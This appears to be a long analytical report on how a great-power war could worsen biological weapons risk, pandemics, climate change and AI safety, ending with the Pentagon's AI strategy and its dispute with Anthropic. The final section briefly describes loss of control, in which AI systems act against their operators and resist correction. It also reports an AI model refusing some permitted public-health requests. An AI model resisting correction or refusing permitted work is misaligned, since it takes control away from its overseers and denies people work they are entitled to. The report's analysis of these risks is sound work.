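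The US State Department now assesses that North Korea has a national offensive biological weapons programme, as Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) reports. The same assessment raises concerns about research in Russia, Iran and China, according to The Washington Times (2025). American officials have both overestimated and underestimated such threats before, so these judgements justify concern but are not proof. A direct war would make them even harder to check, and a government that believed them would have a strong reason to start its own programme.

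### Why armies have rarely used germ weapons

A contagious weapon can infect the army that uses it. In 1942, Japanese troops fell ill after entering areas of eastern China where their own side had spread disease. A captured soldier told American interrogators that more than 10,000 of them became sick and 1,700 died, though these numbers rest on his account alone. Germ weapons also act slowly and depend on the weather, which makes them a poor way to win a battle.

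Nuclear weapons gave the great powers a more reliable threat than biological ones. Britain dropped its offensive biological programme in the 1950s after it acquired the bomb, and Nixon's advisers saw little need for biological weapons as a deterrent. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* finds a clear trend away from such weapons among large states since the Biological Weapons Convention, with few recorded uses. The Soviet programme is a very large exception to this trend, though there is no record of the Soviet Union using its biological weapons in war.

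Fear of infecting their own side deters attackers less when the disease isn't contagious, when they have vaccinated their troops, or when their government expects to fall anyway. This fear also does more to discourage states from using biological weapons than from possessing them. An accident or a disloyal employee can release part of a stockpile that a state never intended to use. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001, although he died before any trial.

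Governments at war can also mistake a natural outbreak for an attack, or falsely call it one. During the Korean War, the Soviet Union, China and North Korea accused the United States of using germ weapons. Nobody has proved the charge, and Soviet documents that emerged in 1998 indicate that officials faked evidence for it. If a strange disease appeared among troops during a war between nuclear powers, their government might have to decide whether to retaliate before scientists knew where the disease came from.

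### Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. According to Alibek, one shift removed a clogged filter without properly recording the removal, and the next shift started production without a replacement. The wind carried the spores away from most of the city. Anthrax rarely passes between people, so the outbreak ended once those exposed had died or recovered.

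Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The KGB took hospital records, but two local pathologists hid their notes and tissue samples. The official story convinced some Western scientists during the 1980s. After the Soviet collapse, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Yeltsin, who had run the region for the Communist Party in 1979, acknowledged that the military was responsible.

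The cover-up also slowed the medical response. The people who ran the plant knew what they made there, but doctors did not identify the disease until one of the pathologists performed an autopsy about a week after the release. Such a delay could do far more harm with a contagious disease. If cases doubled every four days, four weeks of secrecy would allow seven doublings, a 128-fold increase in cases.

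War would make laboratory accidents more likely and give governments more reasons to hide them. A government in a hurry hires inexperienced staff, runs equipment for longer and may regard a safety inspector as a security risk. Admitting a leak would also reveal to the enemy what the laboratory was doing. Accidents are already common. Workers at Camp Detrick caught more than 400 infections on the job between 1943 and 1969, three of them fatal.

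An influenza strain that appeared in 1977 is a better guide to how far an accident could spread. It travelled around the world, and it was almost identical to a strain from the 1950s, which suggests that it escaped from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. No evidence ties it to a weapons programme.

Fighting can also endanger ordinary laboratories. In 2022, the World Health Organization advised Ukraine to destroy its most dangerous samples in case an attack released them. In 2023, fighters in Sudan seized the national public health laboratory in Khartoum and forced out its technicians. No known epidemic resulted in either country. A great-power war could put many more laboratories within range of missiles, including some that hold more dangerous samples.

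### What the First World War did to influenza

The influenza pandemic that began in 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, about 3% of the world's population and several times as many as the fighting. The war helped the virus spread by crowding young men into army camps and then carrying them between continents on troopships. In October 1918 the American army chief, Peyton March, persuaded President Woodrow Wilson to keep the ships sailing even though soldiers were dying of influenza on board.

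War also made it harder to warn the public. Censors in the fighting countries played down the disease, while newspapers in neutral Spain reported it freely, which is partly why people called it Spanish flu. Philadelphia ignored doctors' advice and held a parade to sell war bonds. About 200,000 people attended, and some 12,000 residents died over the next six weeks.

However, the influenza pandemics of 1889–90, 1957 and 1968 all spread without a world war. The first circled the globe in about four months by railway and steamship. Neutral Sweden lost about 0.6% of its people to the 1918 virus, close to the American share. India, far from the main fighting, lost around 5% after failed rains had left many people hungry.

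Sweden's experience suggests that a country could not escape the pandemic by staying out of the war, but it cannot show whether the war made the virus more dangerous for everyone. The biologist Paul Ewald has argued that it did, because the sickest soldiers travelled on crowded trains to crowded hospitals while those with mild cases stayed put, which favoured severe strains. Nobody can test this directly, and researchers still disagree about where the virus came from. Without the war, a pandemic would probably still have happened, but it might have spread more slowly and governments might have responded better.

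The link with war is much clearer for typhus. Lice spread it among crowded people who cannot wash or change their clothes. It killed two to three million people in Russia during the revolution and civil war, when armies and refugees were moving through a starving country.

### Epidemics in recent wars

Yemen has reported more than two million suspected cholera cases since 2016, during a war that wrecked water systems and hospitals. Polio returned to Syria in 2013 after a 14-year absence, once fighting had interrupted vaccination. In the eastern Congo, armed groups attacked health workers during the Ebola outbreak of 2018–20, which killed more than 2,200 people despite a new vaccine.

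Ukraine has controlled infectious disease better than many doctors feared. In 2023 it ended a polio outbreak that had begun before the full-scale invasion. Millions of refugees left, mostly for countries with working hospitals and high vaccination rates, without starting a large epidemic. Drug-resistant infection may be the war's more lasting threat. Surgeons treat large numbers of dirty wounds with antibiotics, often in damaged or crowded hospitals, and doctors elsewhere in Europe have found highly resistant bacteria in patients evacuated from Ukraine.

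All these epidemics stayed regional, and Covid-19 began in a country at peace. Recent wars are therefore stronger evidence that fighting worsens local outbreaks than that it starts pandemics. During those wars, most of the world could also send vaccines, money and staff. In a war among the United States, China and Russia, some of the largest suppliers would be fighting one another, and refugees might flee to countries that were also under attack. A nuclear war would leave even fewer places able to help.

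### Medicine under wartime pressure

War can also speed up medical progress. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but no one could make it in quantity when an Oxford team showed its value early in the Second World War. British factories were overstretched, so the team took the work to the United States, where government laboratories and drug companies developed mass production. In March 1942, treating one American patient used about half the country's supply. By the Normandy landings, manufacturers had produced more than two million doses.

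The American army set up an influenza commission in 1941 because it remembered the 1918 influenza pandemic, and soldiers were receiving the commission's vaccine by 1945. The vaccine worked poorly in 1947, after the virus had changed, but later vaccines built on the research. The United States created the Epidemic Intelligence Service partly because it feared biological attack during the Korean War, and the service's disease investigators have worked on natural outbreaks ever since.

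These gains came mostly from applying existing scientific discoveries, and funders favoured work on diseases that threatened soldiers. Penicillin production also depended on a large industrial ally that German bombers couldn't reach. A future great-power war might leave no such ally safe from attack, although governments would have the same reasons to spend heavily on vaccines and treatments.

### A treaty without inspectors

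The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons, but gives nobody the power to inspect a suspicious laboratory. This is partly because the same equipment can be used for medicine or weapons, and a tiny sample can grow into a large stock, so counting materials proves much less than it does with uranium. The other reason is that the Soviet Union opposed inspections in 1972, and the United States accepted a treaty without them because it had already given up its own germ weapons.

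Governments negotiated over a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention from the 1990s until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspections would miss cheating while exposing biodefence work and companies' secrets. Members are still supposed to report on their laboratories and outbreaks each year, but only about half do, according to Mackby and Katakam (2023) in *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*. The Convention's annual budget was $1.8 million, and its support unit had three staff until members agreed to add a fourth.

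A country that suspects a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention can request consultations under Article V or complain to the United Nations Security Council under Article VI. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, so the procedure is weakest against great powers.

### Russia's allegations and the 2022 conference

Soon after invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia accused the United States of running a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Ukraine owned and operated the laboratories. Their American funding came from a programme to prevent outbreaks, which grew out of work in the 1990s to dismantle Soviet weapons (Lederer 2022). According to UNODA, the UN disarmament office, Russia called a consultation, which ended without agreement, and then became the first country to use Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention, which allows complaints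 to the UN Security Council.

On 2 November 2022 the Security Council voted on Russia's proposal for a commission of all 15 members to investigate its complaint. The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance* (2022) records that only Russia and China voted in favour, three members voted against and ten abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, so it would have failed even without a veto. China's representative said Russia's questions deserved answers. Mexico's said Russia had not supplied the required evidence, and Norway's objected that Russia had written the resolution on its own complaint. India and Brazil argued that the dispute showed the need for binding verification.

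Russia then wanted the Convention's review conference to call for further investigation. On the last day, Russia refused to accept a 14-page review of how the treaty was working, according to *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023), a CBW Events report by the independent observer Richard Guthrie. Because decisions require consensus, the conference dropped the whole review, along with proposals on laboratory safety and a scientific advisory body.

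The conference still created a working group to strengthen the Convention and put verification back on the agenda after a 21-year deadlock. The war was one of several obstacles to doing more. Iran had long opposed the scientific body, and developing countries had complained for decades that export controls denied them equipment and vaccines.

The allegations about Ukraine continued after the conference. In June 2026 the outgoing American intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, released documents about American-funded laboratories in more than 30 countries and accused the Biden administration of hiding them. The programme had been public for years, and the documents do not explicitly mention the risky gain-of-function research that Gabbard alleged, according to Belousova and Metzger's *Biolabore in der Ukraine*. Russian officials presented the release as confirmation of their claims, and a pro-Russian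 bot network published at least six fake videos about it in one day, as the Kyiv Independent's *Tulsi Gabbard's last pass to Russia* reports.

Even if few governments believe them, false accusations can make countries warier of sharing disease samples or accepting help with laboratory safety, and can make a later, genuine warning easier to dismiss. An inspection system would have given other governments better evidence than American and Ukrainian denials, though it could not have stopped Russian propaganda.

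### The talks in December 2026

The working group's final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026 in Geneva, according to UNODA. By the end of its August meeting, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft text. That figure overstates how close they are to a deal, because no part of the text is binding until they accept all of it (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). The draft would create mechanisms for scientific advice and international assistance, but it would leave verification to another group for discussion, so inspections would be years away even if delegates adopted it.

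Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions. But the United States has questioned language about legally binding verification and, in August, held out on several smaller points, including who may fund the assistance. Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov says his country wants a binding verification protocol, according to Novosti's *LAVROV UPOZORIO*. The old dispute over export controls is also unresolved, as NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes.

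Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that failure could waste years of work. Guthrie doubts that many governments would then pay for another long negotiation after the next review conference in 2027. Some delegates have discussed moving the effort to the Geneva Protocol, where technology sharing is not in dispute.

The UN secretary-general has a separate mechanism for investigating the alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. In October 2026, Russia, China, Iran and 15 other countries asked for a review of its 1989 rules, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). A review could modernise or weaken the mechanism, which is the one international tool that does not depend on a Security Council vote.

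### AI and the barriers to biological weapons

Making a biological weapon has always taken more than knowledge. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and the will to kill, yet its biological attacks in the 1990s failed. AI can explain a method or help someone correct a mistake, but a person still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

Kempkey and colleagues think AI will probably increase both the number of attempted terrorist attacks and their chance of success, mainly by making it easier to acquire knowledge and plan. They think the physical work will limit how severe the attacks become, but they are especially unsure about biology. A randomised trial by the research group Active Site found that mid-2025 models had little effect: about 5% of novices with AI completed a set of core laboratory tasks, compared with 7% of those who had only the internet. Those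 models are now old, and the trial provides little evidence about what trained biologists could do with current ones.

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI added stronger safeguards to some models because they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. In August 2026 the chair of the Geneva talks pointed to reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that any new measures must cover such risks.

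A state already has laboratories and experts, so AI would mostly save it time and let a smaller staff do more. That could make a secret programme cheaper and harder to notice. The State Department says China's military is using AI in biological research with possible military applications, though similar research can produce vaccines and better ways to detect outbreaks. AI companies' safeguards mainly restrict the public's use of their models. They would offer little protection against a government at war that had trained its own model or ordered a company to remove the restrictions.

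## How war changes emissions and climate cooperation

Climate change builds up over decades, so a war affects it mainly by changing how much fossil fuel the world burns in the years that follow. The fuel armies use and the fires they start have a much smaller effect. A great-power war could do more harm by delaying the move to clean energy or by interrupting a programme to cool the planet artificially.

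### Emissions from fighting and from armed forces

The Initiative on GHG Accounting of War, a research group, has tracked greenhouse gas emissions from the war in Ukraine since 2022. In *Climate Damage Caused by Russia's War in Ukraine*, its members de Klerk, Shlapak and colleagues (2026) estimate that the war caused 311 million tonnes of emissions in its first four years, including 75 million in the fourth. These figures are in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that converts methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause similar warming.

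| Source | Million tonnes | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting | 114.1 | Fuel for tanks, aircraft and supply lines |
| Rebuilding | 73.3 | Making concrete and steel |
| Fires in the countryside | 70.3 | Combat, and too few firefighters |
| Rerouted flights | 29.8 | Closed Ukrainian and Russian airspace |
| Damaged energy infrastructure | 18.6 | Burning oil depots and escaping gas |
| Refugees | 5.3 | Travel |

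The war's emissions are hard to separate from those that would have happened anyway. Ukraine had wildfires before 2022, for example, and the summers of 2024 and 2025 were unusually hot and dry. Ecoaction's *Climate damage caused by russia's war in Ukraine* therefore compares fires in the war zone with fires in similar landscapes and weather further from the front, and attributes the difference to the fighting. For aviation, it compares real flights in one week before the invasion with those in one week after it. The rebuilding estimate is the least certain of the large ones because much of the concrete and steel has not been produced yet, and some towns may never be rebuilt.

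The war's fourth year added about 0.15% to the world's annual greenhouse gas emissions of roughly 50 billion tonnes. The central estimate of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, is that a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. At that rate, emissions from all four years of the war have warmed it by about 0.00014°C.

Armed forces emit far more than this even when they are not fighting. Scientists for Global Responsibility (2022), a British campaign group, estimated that militaries produced 5.5% of world emissions in 2019, or 2,750 million tonnes, more than Russia's total. The estimate includes the factories that supply armies but not the damage done by fighting. The plausible range is 3.3% to 7%, partly because many governments do not report military emissions to the UN, as CEOBS, a group that monitors the environmental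 effects of conflict, points out.

Most of that 5.5% would be emitted even without a war, so the increase caused by war matters more. *Military spending rises and greenhouse gas emissions* (Parkinson, 2025) reviewed 11 studies and concluded, with high uncertainty, that each extra $100 billion of annual military spending adds about 32 million tonnes of emissions a year. If a great-power war raised world military spending by $5 trillion a year, nearly tripling it, emissions would rise by 1.6 billion tonnes a year at Parkinson's rate, or about 3% of the world total. At the average emissions per dollar implied by the 2019 estimate, they would rise by about 7 billion tonnes, or 14%.

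Total emissions might not rise even at the higher figure, because a war on that scale would also shut down civilian industry and trade. World fossil fuel emissions fell by roughly a sixth in 1945, as the German and Japanese economies collapsed.

### Energy shocks in Europe and the Strait of Hormuz

After Russia invaded Ukraine, the European Union lost most of its Russian pipeline gas. Some countries burned more coal at first, and EU coal-fired generation rose by about 7% in 2022. The gas shortage contributed to this rise, but drought had also cut hydropower and many French nuclear reactors were closed for repairs. Germany built its first terminal for liquefied natural gas (LNG) in under a year. In 2023, EU coal-fired generation fell by about a quarter, to well below its pre-war level, as wind and solar power grew and demand for electricity dropped. Some of the drop in demand came from factories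 that cut production because they could not afford the energy.

Europe also outbid poorer countries for liquefied natural gas, which left Pakistan with blackouts and expensive electricity. Pakistani households and businesses later responded by buying huge numbers of Chinese solar panels.

The Iran war caused a larger shock in 2026 by closing most of the Strait of Hormuz to shipping. By November the world had lost 2.8 billion barrels of oil and 60 billion cubic metres of gas from the Gulf, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), an organisation of mainly oil-importing countries (annual outlook summarised in News, *Hormuz supply shock reshaping how countries meet their energy needs*, 2026). Almost no coal passes through the strait, so when gas became scarce, power companies in Europe and Asia that had both gas and coal plants switched to coal. The IEA had expected world coal demand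 to fall slightly in 2026 but now forecasts a 1.2% rise to a record 8.94 billion tonnes (IEA, *Global coal demand set to increase this year amid Middle East conflict*, 2026).

High oil prices and shortages lowered emissions by making people drive less or switch to electric vehicles. In China, oil use fell by 9% in the second quarter of 2026, enough to cut the country's carbon dioxide emissions by 1% even though coal-fired generation rose (Myllyvirta, *China's CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use*). The Global Carbon Budget, an annual scientific assessment, projects that global fossil-fuel emissions will fall by 0.4% in 2026. Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026) reports that emissions from oil will fall by 1.9% and from gas by 0.3%, while those from coal will rise by 0.6%.

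That fall of about 150 million tonnes is twice the emissions from the fourth year of the war in Ukraine. Emissions had been growing by 0.9% a year, so the gap between 2026 emissions and the earlier trend is larger, at around 500 million tonnes, though the spread of solar power and electric vehicles explains part of it. The fall may not last. Emissions also dipped in 1974, 1981, 1992, 1998 and 2009, then grew again each time, according to Financial Express' *Global CO2 emissions to drop 0.4% this year* (2026).

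The lasting effect of an energy shock depends on what countries build in response. The UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, said the Iran war had "supercharged" the boom in renewable power, according to Carbon Brief's *'Historic breakthrough' in Colombia*. The investment figures are more mixed. IEA's *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* (2026) projects the following spending for 2026.

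| Investment | 2026 spending | Recent trend |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable power | $665 billion | Still growing, but more slowly |
| Electricity grids | Nearly $550 billion | Up almost 20% in a year |
| Oil | Under $500 billion | Third yearly fall in a row |
| Natural gas | $330 billion | Highest in a decade |
| Coal | $180 billion | Highest since 2012 |

Before the war, companies had already decided to spend some of this money, so it is too early to see the full response. War can also make clean energy more expensive by raising interest rates. A solar farm has no fuel bill, but its owner has to borrow most of the cost at the start. On a 25-year loan, a rise in the interest rate from 6% to 9% increases the annual payments by about 30%.

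The evidence so far suggests that these shocks increase coal use for about a year, while their effect on total emissions depends on how much oil and gas consumption falls. Europe's shift to renewables sped up in the few years after its shock. For the Iran war, we only have forecasts of these longer-term effects. The IEA expects renewables and nuclear power to gain most, but thinks some Asian countries will keep coal plants open longer as insurance. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts that renewable electricity generation will grow by more than 8% in 2026 and overtake coal, but it had nearly done so in 2025.

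A war between the United States and China could be worse for clean energy than the wars in Ukraine and Iran, because China makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels and most of its batteries. Countries short of gas during those wars could order more Chinese panels, but many could not do so in a war with China. Their existing panels would keep working for decades, so they would lose growth in solar power rather than current supply. A naval blockade would probably cut off much of China's imported oil. China could electrify more of its transport, but it could also turn more of its coal into liquid fuel, which emits far more carbon dioxide than using oil. High oil prices have already led Chinese companies to use more coal to make chemicals in 2026.

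### Climate diplomacy during conflicts

On 5 August 2022, China suspended climate talks with the United States because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. The two countries are the largest emitters of greenhouse gases, and they had previously kept climate change separate from their other disputes. In November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to resume the talks. A year later, their governments jointly backed tripling the world's renewable power capacity by 2030, and China said its next climate targets would cover all greenhouse gases. Within weeks, countries at COP28, the UN climate conference in Dubai, agreed on a transition away from fossil fuels.

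The suspension shows how easily a dispute over Taiwan can stop climate talks, but there is little sign that it raised emissions. China installed more than twice as much solar power in 2023 as in 2022, mainly for its own economic reasons. Rivalry also helped to win support for America's 2022 climate law, which subsidised domestic factories to compete with Chinese ones. But American tariffs on Chinese solar panels made solar power more expensive.

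Arctic cooperation has been slower to recover. Russia was chairing the Arctic Council, a forum of the eight Arctic states, when it invaded Ukraine. The other seven stopped attending Council meetings in March 2022 and restarted some projects without Russia that June. Working groups began meeting online with Russia again in 2024, but political meetings have not returned to normal. Russia has about half of the Arctic coastline and vast areas of permafrost, frozen ground that releases carbon dioxide and methane as it thaws. With less access to Russian research stations, Western scientists could take longer to notice if the thaw speeds up.

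The latest UN climate conference, COP31, ended in Antalya, Türkiye, on 22 November 2026 without an overarching agreement. Leaders there said wars had drawn attention away from climate change (Los Angeles Times, *World leaders urge stronger and faster action at U.N. climate talks*, 2026). But the talks broke down over an older argument about whether the text should mention fossil fuels. Mail & Guardian reported that the European Union and several island states rejected a draft that left out fossil fuels and referred to carbon capture, which they feared would justify more oil and gas production (*COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen*, 2026). The conference presidency told Hürriyet Daily News that Saudi Arabia eventually accepted a reference to fossil fuels, but that the EU then objected to provisions on trade (*COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues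 despite final pact deadlock*).

For the second year running, the United States sent no official delegation to the UN climate summit. This had more to do with Donald Trump's opposition to climate policy than with any war. A coalition of mostly Democratic politicians brought a group of about 120 people instead, according to *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (2026).

Delegates still agreed on 36 items, including rules for carbon markets and further work on climate finance. Countries also reached the Dubai agreement during wars in Europe and Gaza. War seems to make climate agreements harder to reach mainly when the countries fighting are the ones that need to agree. The UN talks work by consensus among nearly 200 parties, so in a great-power war each side could block texts simply to hurt the other. But each country sets its own emissions target under the 2015 Paris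 Agreement, so governments outside the war could carry on with their plans.

### Years of lost mitigation

If a war delayed every future cut in emissions by five years, the world would emit about 215 billion extra tonnes of carbon dioxide, or five years' worth at today's rate of 43 billion tonnes a year. At 0.45°C per trillion tonnes, this would add about 0.1°C to peak warming. The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, gave the same figure at COP31, according to the Los Angeles Times. A ten-year delay would add about 0.2°C.

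A tenth of a degree of extra warming would cause more deadly heatwaves and failed harvests, but it would not turn moderate warming into extreme warming. The estimate assumes that emissions stay at today's level during the delay. Emissions would fall if the war caused a deep recession, and they could rise if governments rebuilt afterwards with coal power and cheap steel.

### Solar geoengineering and its interruption

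The most studied form of solar geoengineering would use aircraft to spray sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms tiny droplets that reflect sunlight. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines also put sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and it cooled the planet by about 0.5°C for a year or so. No country is known to run a spraying programme. Published cost estimates range from a few billion to tens of billions of dollars a year, which any great power could afford by itself.

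A government might start spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet after a series of lethal heatwaves, and it would be more likely to act alone if war or rivalry had ended the talks in which it could seek consent. The spraying would affect the whole world. If the monsoon then failed in a rival country, scientists could not quickly tell whether the spraying was to blame, but the rival's leaders might treat the failure as an attack. A 1977 treaty bans hostile changes to the environment. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated it after American aircraft seeded clouds to flood supply routes during the Vietnam War. However, the treaty allows peaceful projects, and the two sides would probably disagree about whether the spraying was peaceful.

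Starting a programme also creates a new danger, because a war could stop the spraying. The droplets fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, while much of the carbon dioxide they offset stays in the air for centuries. Most of the hidden warming would therefore return within a decade or two of the spraying stopping, which researchers call termination shock. If the programme had been hiding 1°C of warming and all of it returned in ten years, the planet would warm about four times as fast as it does now. Farmers and wildlife would have far less time to adapt than if the same warming had been gradual.

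The climate researchers Andy Parker and Peter Irvine have argued that such a shock would be easier to prevent than it sounds, because a gap of a few months would do little harm, spare aircraft would be fairly cheap, and many countries would want to restart the spraying. A great-power war is one of the few events that could defeat these precautions. The aircraft and their bases would be easy targets, and the other countries able to take over might be fighting too. Seth Baum and his colleagues call this a "double catastrophe", in which people struggling to recover from one disaster face rapid warming as well. After a large nuclear war, soot might cool the planet first, and the warming would follow as it cleared.

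The danger would arise only if a large programme existed before the war and was then interrupted for a year or more. It would grow with the amount of warming the programme had been offsetting. A programme that offset 0.2°C could stop suddenly without much harm.

### How much war could change the odds of extreme warming

Ord gives two reasons why extreme warming looks less likely than it did when he published *The Precipice* in 2020. First, emissions are well below RCP 8.5, the highest of four standard scenarios and the basis of many of the direst predictions. He thinks the world is heading for somewhere between the lowest two. Second, the IPCC has narrowed its estimate of climate sensitivity, which is roughly how much the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Its likely range used to be 1.5–4.5°C, with about a one-in-six chance of a higher value. The range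 is now 2.5–4°C, with a 95% chance that the value is below 5°C.

War could undo only the first of these improvements, because emissions depend on what people do, while the second improvement came from better measurement of climate sensitivity, a physical property of the planet. Returning to RCP 8.5 would take much more than a delay in cutting emissions. In that scenario, annual carbon dioxide emissions rise to more than twice today's level by 2100, which would require decades of growth in coal use. A war bad enough to stop the spread of solar power for that long would probably also prevent the economic growth needed to burn so much coal.

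The IEA's scenarios based on existing or announced policies lead to 2.5–2.9°C of warming, according to A News, so the damage would be severe even without a war. War seems to add little existential risk through climate change. In 2020 Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change over the next century at about 1 in 1,000. If a great-power war were certain and doubled that chance, it would add 0.1 percentage points, compared with the 1.7 points of total risk that Ord attributed to the possibility of such a war. The 0.1-point figure could be too low, mainly because Ord's estimate did not assume a world that depended on solar geoengineering by aircraft to stay cool.

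## How war pressure changes the way AI is built and used

A government could change how its armed forces use AI within weeks, whereas a war would affect the climate over decades. A state at war may accept an unreliable system because it weighs the risk of using it against the risk of losing. A state that only expects a war may do the same, since falling behind in peacetime could mean defeat later. People may deliberately use AI to do harm, or a system may fail by accident. The most serious danger is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them.

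### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety effort s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

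A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. War could push enmity towards 1, because each government would expect a victorious rival to use the AI against it.

Suppose n teams are competing and none knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team reduces its safety effort by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the reduction makes a disaster more likely, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, the teams take full precautions.

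If two rival states have µ = 0.8 and a peacetime enmity of 0.5, each chooses a safety effort of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. If war raises enmity to 1, safety effort falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60%, although the technology is the same. A third state in the wartime race would raise it to 73%.

The race leaves both states worse off, even if they hate each other. The formula for this model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives each state an expected payoff of 0.2 in the wartime example. If both took full precautions, each would win half the time without a disaster, for a payoff of 0.5. They don't reach that outcome because each could improve its own chances of winning by being slightly less careful than the other.

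Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know more about one another. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for the same two states.

| What each state knows | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 20% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 64% | 73% |
| Both capabilities | 49% | 73% |

Not knowing a rival's strength is safest only if states also don't know their own, which is unlikely once they have working systems. A state that knows its own strength but not its rival's may take risks even when it has a comfortable lead. In this example, hiding progress from the rival therefore makes a peacetime race more dangerous but makes no difference in wartime.

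### Which assumptions drive the result

The model's most important assumption is that skimping on safety gives a team a large advantage. If µ were 2 instead of 0.8, two states with full enmity would take complete precautions, because capability would matter much more than skimping. The model also assumes that the race ends with the first success. A state that expected to catch up a few months later would have less reason to gamble. Finally, the model assumes that leaders know how dangerous their choices are. Leaders who dismissed the danger would take even fewer precautions.

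The teams in the model choose their safety effort only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that keep adjusting their speed, from a complete pause to full speed. When the danger is moderate, both racing and going slowly can be stable. Going slowly is easier to sustain if safety research advances quickly or if the companies care more about the future. A government that could lose a war within months has less reason to care about safety several years from now, so war could push states towards racing.

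Racing can also reduce safety even when no one chooses to neglect it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that faster development leaves less time to use AI systems at each level of capability for safety research before stronger systems arrive. A state might spend more on safety during a race and still know less about each new model when it starts using the model.

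### Wartime rules before a war

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, adopted some of these attitudes before the United States attacked Iran. In a memo dated 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), its secretary, Pete Hegseth, described military AI as a race and told officials to treat risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". He wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". The memo doesn't define alignment, which in AI research means making a system do what people intend.

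Hegseth ordered officials to make new AI models available to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. He listed testing and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. He also wanted all three million military and civilian staff to have access to AI.

Short tests are most likely to miss rare failures. If a model makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 uses, testers would need about 30,000 realistic trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With 3,000 trials, they would have about a 26% chance. If three million people each used the model once a day, the mistake would happen about 300 times a day. However, a 30-day deadline could improve safety if the new model is more reliable than the one it replaces.

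The strategy also gives AI systems more to do. One project develops agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for work ranging from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. An agent that can only summarise reports may mislead an officer, but one that can send orders or change computer networks can cause damage before anybody notices. An AI system would also need such permissions to resist correction.

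### The dispute over Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's AI model Claude in 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with surveillance data.

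Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance, which he called illegal, or in weapons that work without human involvement. The dispute was therefore partly about who should decide how the military uses AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call the company in real time if it needed an exception, but a commander under missile attack could not wait for that call.

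The government also pointed out that in 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The incident modestly supports the Pentagon's worry, because a refusal that only delays a health official could be disastrous in combat.

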